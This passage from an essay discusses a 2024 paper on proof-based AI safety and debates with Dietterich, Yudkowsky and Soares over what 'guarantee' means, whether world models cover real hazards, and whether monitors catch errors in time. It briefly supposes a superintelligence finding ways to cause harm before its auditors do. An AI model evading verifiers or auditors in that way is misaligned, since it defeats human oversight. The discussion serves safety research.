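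Some of the dispute is about the word "guarantee". In the 2024 paper, it always means a guarantee relative to a world model, and it can be an estimate of a risk limit that becomes correct only as computing time grows without bound. Many readers will take it to mean that the harm will not happen. Another participant in the exchange with Dietterich liked the word because shops use it too. A shop's guarantee is a promise about what the customer will get, and people understand that it isn't a mathematical proof.

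If everyone said "proved, given these assumptions", Dietterich and the post's author would disagree little about what a proof can establish. They might still differ on priorities. Dietterich wants organisations to keep monitoring a system and updating its design after deployment. The author accepts this but wants to finish the tractable proofs without waiting for that work.

Other disagreements are about facts, and experiments could help settle some of them. One is whether a model of a system such as a power grid can be broad enough to cover the real hazards and still let a controller do useful work. Teams working on such applications could provide evidence. Another is whether monitors can detect a wrong model early enough for a backup to help. The earlier cases suggest that this depends heavily on the system, since the robot had too little warning of a wet floor but plenty of warning of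 worn brakes.

The dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares is also factual, but harder to test safely, because they predict what a superintelligence built with present methods would do. Dalrymple and colleagues take the danger from such an AI seriously too, but hope that a verifier could prevent it from causing harm. The world model would then have to cover the ways the AI could cause harm, including any that the AI discovers before its auditors do.
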